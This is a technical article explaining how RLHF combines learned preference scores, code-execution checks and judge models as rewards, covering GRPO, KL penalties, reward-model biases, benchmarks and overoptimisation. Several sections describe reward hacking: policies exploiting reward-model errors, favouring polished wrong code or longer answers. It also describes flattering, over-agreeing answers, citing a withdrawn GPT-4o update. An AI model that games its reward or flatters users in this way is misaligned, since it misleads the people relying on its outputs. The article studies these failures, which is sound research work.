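# Combining learned preference scores with code execution and judge models as rewards in RLHF

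## How scores train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores for its own answers. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scorer gives each response a number, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. RLHF comes late in a model's development, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, after supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers. One reason to add RLHF, given in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), is that scores can lead a model to better responses than the example answers contain.

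In RLHF, people compare two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices, usually under the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one response is preferred. The reward model then scores responses during training, because there are too many for people to score. Its output, the *preference score*, is a prediction and can be wrong. For some tasks, a score can also come from running a program that the model has written or from having another language model judge its answer. Developers now use these signals together. For example, the report on *GLM-5* (2026), a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes a reward system that mixes fixed rules, learned scores and judgements by language models.

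### The training loop

The language model in training is the *policy*, and the number a response receives is its *reward*. One round of training goes as follows.

1. Take a prompt and sample several responses to it from the policy. These responses are a *group*.
2. Score every response in the group.
3. Convert each score into an *advantage*, which expresses how much better the response scored than its group.
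4. Adjust the policy's weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.
5. In the same adjustment, penalise the policy for drifting away from a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this training began.

Each new round samples from the updated policy, so the scorer scores responses that its earlier scores helped to produce. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek ran this loop on about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampling 64 responses to each question and updating the policy once after each round. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems.

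### Three scorers, and two ways in which they differ

The training loop works the same way whatever produces the score. A reward model takes the prompt and response together and outputs one number. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually build a reward model by converting a language model, adding a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a score. The converted model generates no text.

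An *execution check* runs the policy's code against tests and records which ones pass. It is one kind of *verifier*, a scorer that checks a response against a stated standard. Zeng and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose developers ran its code against test cases from the programming site LeetCode.

A *judge model* is a language model that reads the response, usually reasons about it in text, and returns a verdict or a score. It often works from a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the judge marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. Faults have negative weights, so a response that meets every positive criterion and has none of the faults earns 1.

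These scorers differ in speed and reliability, but the two are not simply related. A reward model needs one pass through its network. A judge model that reasons needs a further computation for each token it writes. An execution check has to wait for the program to run, and often for a machine to run it on. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes the steps for a coding agent. A sandbox builds the software environment for the task and confirms that it starts in the right state, and then the agent does its work. The system brings in the tests from outside only after the agent has finished, then runs and deletes them, so the agent never sees them.

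Running code takes time, and the score can still be wrong, since good code can fail if the sandbox crashes. *Train What You Deploy* therefore treats a failed starting state as an environment fault and discards the attempt, and *GLM-5* likewise excludes failures caused by a collapsed environment. Some strict verifiers are also fast. An exact-match check, for example, takes almost no time to compare a final answer with the known answer, and it is as much a verifier as a test suite is. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a related check that gives a reward of 1 if the response is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise.

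*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, argues for using programs as scorers. It reasons that a program returns the same score every time, instantly and with almost no compute, while a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws the policy can find. The point about compute fits an answer match much better than a test suite that needs its own container. A program's score can also be consistently wrong, since tests that omit a case will pass the same broken program on every run. According to the *GLM-5* report, rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express, learned scorers that output a number are efficient and steady but easier for the policy to exploit, and judge models are harder to exploit but give noisier scores.

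### One prompt, four responses

In this example, the prompt asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The policy writes four responses, and a reward model and an execution check score each one. The execution check gives 1 if the code passes every test and 0 if it does not. The scores are illustrative.

| Response | What it is like | Preference score | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
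| A | Correct and terse | 1 | 1 |
| B | Correct and well explained | 2 | 1 |
| C | Polished, but wrong on lists of even length | 3 | 0 |
| D | Wrong and messy | -2 | 0 |

Response C might sort the list and return the element at index n // 2, where n is the list's length. This correctly gives 2 for [1, 2, 3], but it gives 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4], whose median is 2.5. The mistake is easy to miss when the response has tidy formatting and a confident explanation.

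### From scores to advantages

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, computes the advantage of response *i* from the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ of the *G* responses in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), estimates the expected reward with an extra network, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's average reward instead.

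When the preference scores alone serve as rewards, the mean reward is 1, and the four responses differ from it by 0, 1, 2 and -3. The squares of those differences average 3.5, so the (population) standard deviation is 1.87. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of 0 for A, 0.53 for B, 1.07 for C and -1.60 for D. Training therefore reinforces C, a wrong answer, twice as strongly as B, the highest-scoring correct one, and neither reinforces nor discourages A, which also works.

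A response's advantage depends on the other responses in its group. A's advantage is zero only because D's very low score lowers the average. Without D, the same preference scores would give A an advantage of -1.22, B 0 and C 1.22, and training would make a correct function less likely and a broken one more likely.

The formula has other consequences for anyone who wants to mix scorers. Adding 10 to every reward in the group changes nothing, and neither does multiplying every reward by 10. This suits a reward model, which learns from comparisons and whose scores have no natural zero. But a group in which every response earns the same reward teaches almost nothing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this holds however many of the responses were wrong: if all four median functions failed their tests, all four advantages would be zero.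 (In practice a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies rare results. With pass-or-fail rewards and 64 responses, a lone success receives an advantage of 7.94, whereas each of 32 successes would receive 1. Lambert calls this a bias towards prompts on which nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong, and describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. It is unclear whether this is an improvement, because the prompts that lose weight include hard ones on which only one response succeeded, and those may be the most worth learning from.

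### Changing the policy

The advantage then acts as a multiplier on the update. In its simplest form, the change to the policy's weights $\theta$ is

$$\Delta\theta \propto A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to response $y_i$ on prompt $x$. The gradient is the direction that makes the response more probable. A positive advantage moves the weights that way, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and the size of the advantage sets the force.

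When the scorer gives one score for the whole response, GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in it. In response C, the line that sorts the list correctly, the line that picks the wrong element and the cheerful explanation all receive an advantage of 1.07. Only comparison across many groups can separate the useful parts from the harmful ones, and only if the scores reflect the difference.

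Large steps can wreck a policy, so GRPO borrows a safeguard from PPO. It compares the current probability of each token with its probability under the version of the policy that wrote the response. Call that ratio $\rho$. The objective for a response is the average over its tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

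If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, for example, this batch stops raising the probability of a token in C once it has risen by 20%, and stops lowering the probability of a token in D once it has fallen by 20%. This limits the size of each round's step. It does not prevent many small steps in the same wrong direction, which the second term is meant to do.

### The penalty for drift

A policy that pursues the reward model's score alone may learn to exploit the reward model's errors. This is *reward hacking*: raising the reward without doing the task better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as the reason why RLHF typically maximises the reward minus a penalty:

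$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. A simple estimate of the divergence takes each token the policy has written and subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's. If the policy gives a token probability 0.8 and the reference model gives it 0.4, that token contributes log 2, or about 0.69. PPO traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO keeps it as a separate term, so GRPO's advantages depend only on the scores.

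Zeng and colleagues give the exact solution to this objective. The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the four median functions were the only possible responses and the reference model wrote each a quarter of the time. With the preference score as the reward and a heavy penalty, $\beta = 10$, the best policy writes C 30% of the time, B 27%, A 25% and D 18%. With a lighter penalty, $\beta = 1$, it writes C 66% of the time, B 24%, A 9% and D less than 1%. C is the most likely response at every positive $\beta$. The penalty controls how closely the policy follows the preference score, but it contains no information about which functions work.

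The penalty has a further weakness, which *ARMOR* (2026) examines. It discourages the policy from writing things that the reference model would seldom write, but does not directly discourage it from abandoning good responses that the reference model also wrote. The policy can therefore collapse onto a few shortcuts and incur only a small penalty, provided the reference model already used them. In the median example, a policy that wrote C every time would have a divergence of only log 4, about 1.39. Raising $\beta$ is a crude remedy, because at 1.0, the extreme value in the *ARMOR* experiments, the penalty resisted all deviations alike. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) also describes this trade-off, in which the penalty helps to prevent incoherent text but limits how far the policy can move towards something better.

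Some evidence suggests that a small KL penalty still helps, at least early in training. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model to write database queries. Without a KL penalty, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy soon levelled off. A second run used $\beta = 0.005$ for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and no penalty after that. Its entropy fell more slowly, and its accuracy kept rising well past the point where the first run's had levelled off. Variety is especially important for GRPO because near-identical responses tend to get identical scores, which provide no training signal. However, the comparison covers only one small model on one kind of task.

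Other developers have been dropping the penalty. In *Lecture 10* of a course on this kind of training, Lambert reports that neither *GLM-5* nor Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses it. TMax, a training recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, also leaves it out, because its developers found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. These recipes focus instead on keeping the policy close to the version that wrote the responses. Lambert attributes the change to the source of the reward, saying that verifiers are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. This justifies relaxing the penalty when tests supply the reward, but not when the reward is a preference score, under which C is still the best of the four.

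## What a learned preference score measures

A reward model that ranks the broken median function C first may be predicting people's choices accurately, because people may well choose C. Training on the preference score can therefore reinforce broken code even when the reward model predicts those choices perfectly.

### From comparisons to a score

Each item of training data is a prompt, two responses to it and a record of which one an annotator chose. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response has a hidden strength, a positive number $p$, and that response 1 beats response 2 with probability $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. A response of strength 3 would beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. A neural network can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so the usual form, which Lambert derives, writes each strength as $e^r$ and has the network output $r$, the score. Dividing the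 top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_1}$ gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The predicted win rate depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, 2 about 88% and 3 about 95%. In the median example, the scores predict that annotators will choose C over B 73% of the time, over A 88% of the time and over D more than 99% of the time.

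Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. The gradient of the loss with respect to this score gap has a magnitude equal to the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Training therefore pushes the scores most strongly on the pairs that the model gets most wrong.

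Disagreement among annotators stops the gap from growing without limit. If 80% of them choose B over A, the average loss is lowest when B's predicted win rate is also 80%, at a gap of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. A perfectly fitted gap is thus the logarithm of the odds that an annotator chooses one response over the other. When a pair has only one recorded choice, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, which can lead to overfitting. Lambert says developers usually make only one pass through the data to avoid this. A second pass can help, however. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that 8 of the 18 best reward models they trained were trained with two passes.

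### Scores have no shared zero

Suppose a reward model adds to every score an amount $s(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the response. The amount cancels:

$$\big[r(x,y_1)+s(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_2)+s(x)\big] = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

Adding the same number $s(x)$ to the score of every response to a prompt $x$ changes neither the predicted win rates nor the loss. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that training could return any of these equivalent reward models, even with unlimited data. If four median functions score 1, 2, 3 and -2, then 101, 102, 103 and 98 would fit the comparisons equally well. A score of 2 is therefore neither good nor bad in itself, and a function that scores 2 doesn't necessarily answer its prompt worse than a poem that scores 5 answers another. The comparisons give no basis for a rule such as "discard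 every response that scores below zero". GRPO avoids the problem because $s(x)$ also cancels out of its advantages.

The gap between two scores is less arbitrary because it corresponds to a win rate, but gaps are still not comparable across reward models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) uses score gaps only to describe a single model, and compares models by which response each one scores higher.

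GRPO also discards the overall size of the gaps between scores, so it can turn near-ties into large advantages. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. A correct answer scores 4.48, a copy that names the wrong quantum effect scores 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer scores 4.66. On the Bradley-Terry reading, the gap of 0.18 between the long wrong answer and the correct one means the long wrong answer would win only 54% of the time. If these three answers formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be -0.65, -0.76 and 1.41, which would push the model strongly towards the long wrong answer.

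### Scoring one response or a pair

The reward models described so far are *pointwise*, meaning they score one response at a time. A *pairwise* reward model, or preference model, reads the prompt and both responses together and outputs one number for the comparison. This number replaces the gap between the two scores in the loss. It can't contain a hidden $s(x)$, which makes the model's uncertainty easier to estimate.

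A pairwise model can also represent cyclic preferences, which pointwise scores cannot. Annotators might choose response B over A for its explanation and C over B for its polish, yet choose A over C because seeing A's terse, correct function next to C makes C's mistake obvious. Pointwise scores put the three in a single order, so they must get at least one of these comparisons wrong.

Comparing responses in pairs takes more computation and adds a new source of error. Scoring 64 responses one at a time takes 64 passes, while comparing every pair takes 2,016. The order of the two responses can affect the result, so Xu and colleagues train on each pair in both orders. They calculate a response's advantage by averaging its predicted gaps with all the other responses in its group. For response C, gaps of 1, 2 and 5 would give an advantage of 2.67.

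### What the number estimates

A preference score estimates which response the annotators who labeled the training data would choose, given what they could see when they chose. Some of those annotators may be language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a dataset of 40 million comparisons, 26 million of them curated, built from human labels and the judgments of language models that followed human guidance. Scores learned from such data partly predict what those language models would choose.

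The score also rates a text as a reply to a particular prompt, so it is a poor measure of general approval. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested whether reward models score a morally acceptable action above an unacceptable one. One 70-billion-parameter model scored the acceptable action higher in 39% of pairs when every action appeared as the reply to the same fixed question, and in 99.6% when the prompt included an instruction.

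The preference score does not reflect errors that annotators cannot detect. Someone who reads C without testing it on a list of even length has no reason to mark it down. If 70% of annotators choose C over B, the ideal gap is 0.85 in C's favour, and collecting more comparisons from the same people will only make the estimate of that gap more precise. Annotators with time to run the code would produce different data and a different score.

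A reward model can also miss errors that its annotators would have caught. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo et al., 2026) tested eight reward models on answers to questions about law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys drafted or revised the sound answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to contain a single planted flaw, and law students reviewed the pairs. The models scored the sound answer higher in only 46% to 79% of pairs for one of the two kinds of broken reasoning, and in 87% to 100% for the other. These results show that reward models miss some expert-confirmed errors, but not whether the original annotators would have missed them too or the models failed to learn what the annotators knew.

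Usefulness over time is harder still to capture, because annotators compare answers before anyone has acted on them. Suppose a person asks whether to leave a job and open a café. One answer praises the idea, and another points out that the rent exceeds the projected income. If annotators prefer the praise, that answer wins the comparison, and the data won't include the café's later closure. (OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering.) To measure how far scores depart from lasting usefulness, researchers would need to know what happened to people who followed the advice.

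The gap also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. If every annotator finds B very slightly better than A, they all choose B and the gap keeps growing. If 60% find B slightly better and 40% find A far better, the ideal gap still favours B, by 0.41. Annotators often do rate the strength of their preference, but according to Lambert most developers reduce the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected". Llama 2's developers were an exception and subtracted a margin from the gap inside the loss, so that a response rated 5 had to score well above one rated 2. They dropped the margin for Llama 3, after its benefits diminished.

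A gap near zero can arise because half the annotators prefer the terse A and half prefer B, which includes an explanation. It can also arise because everyone finds them equally good, or because the training data contains too few similar pairs. Xu and colleagues note that more data can fix a shortage of similar pairs but cannot remove real disagreement.

Training can make a model almost always write the response that only a modest majority of annotators prefer. Suppose 60% of annotators choose response B over response A, and the reference model writes each response half the time. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes B 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value that Malik and colleagues used in their training experiments, it writes B more than 99.9% of the time.

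### Biases towards length, style and agreement

RM-Bench measures how much reward models favour style over substance. Each of its 1,327 prompts has a correct and an incorrect response or, for safety questions, a suitable and an unsuitable one. Each response is written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In most cases GPT-4o wrote both responses, so a reward model cannot succeed just by recognising which one came from a stronger model. The benchmark uses unit tests to check code, known answers to check mathematics, and human reviewers to check the facts in chat responses.

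Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine combinations per prompt. The styles match in "normal" comparisons, the correct response is more elaborate in "easy" ones, and the incorrect response is more elaborate in "hard" ones. Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The best overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored the correct response higher in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. In hard comparisons on mathematics and code, its accuracy was 28.4% and 30.7%. All three kinds of comparison use the same answers, so the 42-point drop from easy to hard comes from presentation.

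SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a language model whose own probabilities served as scores, did better on the hard comparisons (69.4%) than on the easy ones (57.5%), which suggests a bias towards brief answers rather than elaborate ones. RM-Bench changes length and detail together, so its results do not show how much of the effect is due to length alone.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) separates features such as vagueness and length. One prompt instructs a language model to rewrite an answer so that it sounds broad but says little about any single point. Another produces a more concrete version of about the same length. If a reward model favours the vague version, length cannot be the reason.

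The legal pairs in HARVE also control for length, with flawed answers averaging 1.01 times as many words as sound ones. The eight reward models still made many mistakes. When the flawed answer cited fake or unsupported authority, they scored the sound answer higher in 55% to 90% of pairs. On the set's general-purpose pairs from an older benchmark, where polished writing hides a flaw, they did so in 72% to 88%.

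To test for excessive agreement with the user, Liu, Bo and colleagues paired sound answers with flawed ones that sided too readily with the user or left out necessary caveats. The models scored the sound answer higher in 63% to 86% of these pairs, but accuracy varied widely by type of flaw. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored the sound answer higher in only 21% of pairs where the flawed answer lacked caveats, but in 99% of pairs for another kind of over-agreement. The exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that accuracy varies by type, because each type has only about 70 test pairs and one model wrote all the flawed legal answers.

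These biases are partly in the vector that converts the reward model's internal representation of a response into a score. Liu, Bo and colleagues took pairs in which a model had scored a flawed answer above a sound one, and found the average direction from the sound answer's representation to the flawed one's. They then removed that direction from the scoring vector, without retraining. Accuracy on the targeted flaws rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B improved from 32% to 64% in chat and from 26% to 47% in code, but fell from 36% to 29% in mathematics.

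A policy can inherit its reward model's bias. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of different sizes for training a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy tended to raise its score by writing longer responses when the reward model had 7 billion parameters, but response lengths were much more stable when the reward model had 72 billion.

### What the benchmarks test

RewardBench 2 covers a wider range of skills than RM-Bench but does not vary style systematically. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. Five of its six parts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions ("answer without the letter u"), mathematics, safety and staying on topic. In each of these, the reward model must score the one right response above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

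The sixth part, Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as "name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and keeps the gaps among right answers smaller than the gap between right and wrong. Otherwise, training could push the policy toward saying "red" more strongly than it pushes it away from saying "brown". RewardBench 2 has no section on code, so it is less useful for deciding whether a preference score can replace running a program.

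The table combines results from Malik and colleagues, Liu, Yao and colleagues, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) and *Skill-RM* (2026). All figures are percentages, and a dash marks a breakdown missing from these sources.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench average | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 70.1 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
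| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 81.1 | 91.5 | 84.1 | 67.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 82.6 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | – | – | – |

The V2 models, released in 2025, gain more than 20 points on the hard comparisons but barely improve on the easy ones, where scores were already high. Style therefore affects the scores of newer reward models much less. This change barely shows on RewardBench 2, where the older 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and the newer 3-billion-parameter Llama model are within a point of each other, although they are 26 points apart on RM-Bench's hard comparisons.

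Most of these reward models are still weak on code. The eight reward models that Liu, Bo and colleagues tested scored the correct program higher in 25% to 52% of the hard code comparisons, so none clearly beat guessing. The strongest model in the table was not among the eight, and its average of 92.8% suggests that it would do considerably better.

A good benchmark score also doesn't rule out every bias. Across 24 models, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with avoiding racial stereotypes (rank correlation 0.56) but not with avoiding gender stereotypes (-0.37).

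### Does benchmark accuracy predict training results?

Benchmark accuracy predicts results well when a reward model only has to choose among finished responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven evaluations. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

The relationship between RewardBench 2 score and performance was much weaker when reward models were used to train a policy. Among 17 reward models used with PPO, the lowest-scoring ones produced worse policies, but all those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 raised the policy's average across nine evaluations by about the same amount, from 54 to about 60. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or were trained on different kinds of prompts. In those cases, some of the highest-scoring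 reward models barely helped.

Other experiments give mixed results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse policies. Liu, Yao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench accuracy and training results, but they tested only four reward models. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used GRPO to train policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on CARE, its benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60% of the variation in results, while accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10%. Tests that resemble the intended use seem to predict training results better, but still imperfectly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual people's preferences,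 has a rank correlation of only 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.14 or less for two other benchmarks.

Two scorers with similar accuracy can also differ in how easily a policy exploits them. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same policy separately with two reward models that had similar benchmark scores and reasoned before comparing responses. The reward rose steadily with both, but the policy improved with one and collapsed with the other.

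*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation. Accuracy measures how often a reward model puts two responses in the right order, regardless of how far apart it scores them, but training depends on that distance. The relevant quantity is *reward variance*, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, over the responses that the policy is likely to write for a prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so reducing the variance a thousandfold raises this minimum time tenfold.

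A reward model can be perfectly accurate and still produce scores with very low variance. For example, it might score B, A, C and D at 0.02, 0.01, 0 and -0.01. The order is right, since both working functions come first, but subtracting the mean leaves advantages of at most 0.015, so the policy hardly changes. Putting all scores on a common scale may not help, because the reward model might score sensible answers far above gibberish but give nearly equal scores to all the sensible ones, which are the ones the policy writes.

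In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with each of six reward models, using a separate, high-quality reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. They built one of the six by shrinking the gaps between the stand-in's scores while keeping their order, which gave it perfect accuracy but a reward variance of only 0.11. The other five ranked the policy's own responses correctly only 59% to 66% of the time, but had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. After one pass through the data, improvement as measured by the stand-in had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and -0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was higher, at 0.94. The policy improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. Early in training, some of the less accurate models also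 produced more improvement than the stand-in did when used directly as the reward.

The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial sixth model, and Razin and colleagues say that it would not hold for every set of reward models. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which would undo a uniform shrinking of the gaps between them. The main experiment used a method without that division, but the paper reports that its conclusions extend to GRPO. Dividing also cannot supply missing information. If a reward model barely separates the responses in a group, the division magnifies whatever small errors decide their order.

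High variance in a reward model's scores does not guarantee that it will train a policy well. Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models, and the least accurate had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in the measure that stood in for human preferences. The best of the four also differed between policies, because variance depends on which responses a policy tends to write. Less accurate reward models also carry a risk that, in long runs, true quality can start to fall while the score keeps rising.

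Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) add in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some ranking mistakes do little harm. If a reward model ranks a bad response above a better one but scores the bad response below the policy's average, the bad response still has a negative advantage, so training discourages it. A low score for a mediocre response can even help by keeping the policy from settling on it before finding something better. They therefore devised an accuracy measure that ignores ranking mistakes when every inferior response scores below the policy's average.

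Across 13 reward models and four small policies, this measure usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. For now, a developer can learn more from a short training run with the intended policy than from a benchmark ranking. Malik and colleagues likewise advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe in their own setup instead of using the finished model.

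## Using the preference score as the main reward

A reward model can score a response to any prompt, including one with no test to run, such as a request for a poem or an apology. It gives nearly every response in a group a different score, so it can rank four broken functions that all fail their tests and would otherwise give GRPO no training signal. It also takes little enough compute to run on every response. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) lists summarisation, question answering and general assistance among the hard-to-judge tasks for which developers had already adopted learned scores.

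Their paper measures the main drawback, *overoptimisation*: past some point, further training raises the preference score while the quality of the responses falls.

### Why quality should eventually fall

The argument has three premises.

1. The score tracks quality on responses like those in the reward model's training data.
2. Training moves the policy towards responses unlike those.
3. Favouring high scores favours responses that the reward model overrates, as well as good ones.

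The policy should therefore improve at first and later get worse. The four median functions are a small example of this. If the reference model writes each of them a quarter of the time, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ does the following:

| KL penalty | Average preference score | Functions that work |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before training | 1.00 | 50% |
| $\beta = 5$ | 1.60 | 52% |
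| $\beta = 1$ | 2.55 | 33% |
| $\beta = 0.3$ | 2.96 | 4% |

The score rises throughout, whether a heavy penalty leads training to mostly remove D, which is messy and wrong, or a light one leads it to concentrate on C, which is polished but wrong.

The premise about familiar responses is only loosely true. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a T5 language model from different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models matched the annotators' choices 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On the harder matched pairs in HARVE, the eight reward models that Liu, Bo and colleagues tested scored the sound answer higher in 68% to 84% of cases overall. Reward models therefore make errors that a policy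 can exploit from the start of training.

Evidence for the shift to unfamiliar responses is stronger. As RLHF went on, the rankings that Eisenstein's reward models gave the policy's summaries diverged, especially when the KL penalty was light and the reward models came from different pretraining runs. In the comparison data for a dialogue task, about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected responses were lists. The researchers examined policies trained with five different reward models, and in three of those policies about half the responses were lists.

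As for selecting errors, Gao and colleagues work through a simple case. Suppose the score is the true quality $q$ plus an independent error $e$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Then a response with score $s$ has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If quality and error have equal variance, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better than average. Expected quality still rises with the score, so this kind of error makes training less effective but doesn't reverse it. Expected quality can fall only if the score relates to quality differently among the highest-scoring responses than among ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. Longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond the lengths it contains.

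Errors in the preference score do much more harm when the KL penalty is light. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives the exact loss in true reward from training on a flawed score, which depends on $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. Overrating a response by 1 point multiplies its probability under the best policy by 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

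### The 2022 experiment

Measuring the decline directly would require human judgements of many responses at every stage of training. To avoid that expense, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of human annotators to label the better response in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models on 90,000 of those labels, optimised a policy against each proxy's score, and tracked the gold score during optimisation.

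They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

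Each method has its own coefficients. Roughly, $a$ sets how quickly optimisation produces gains and $b$ how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. The best-of-*n* curve, chosen using at most 1,000 responses per prompt, also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

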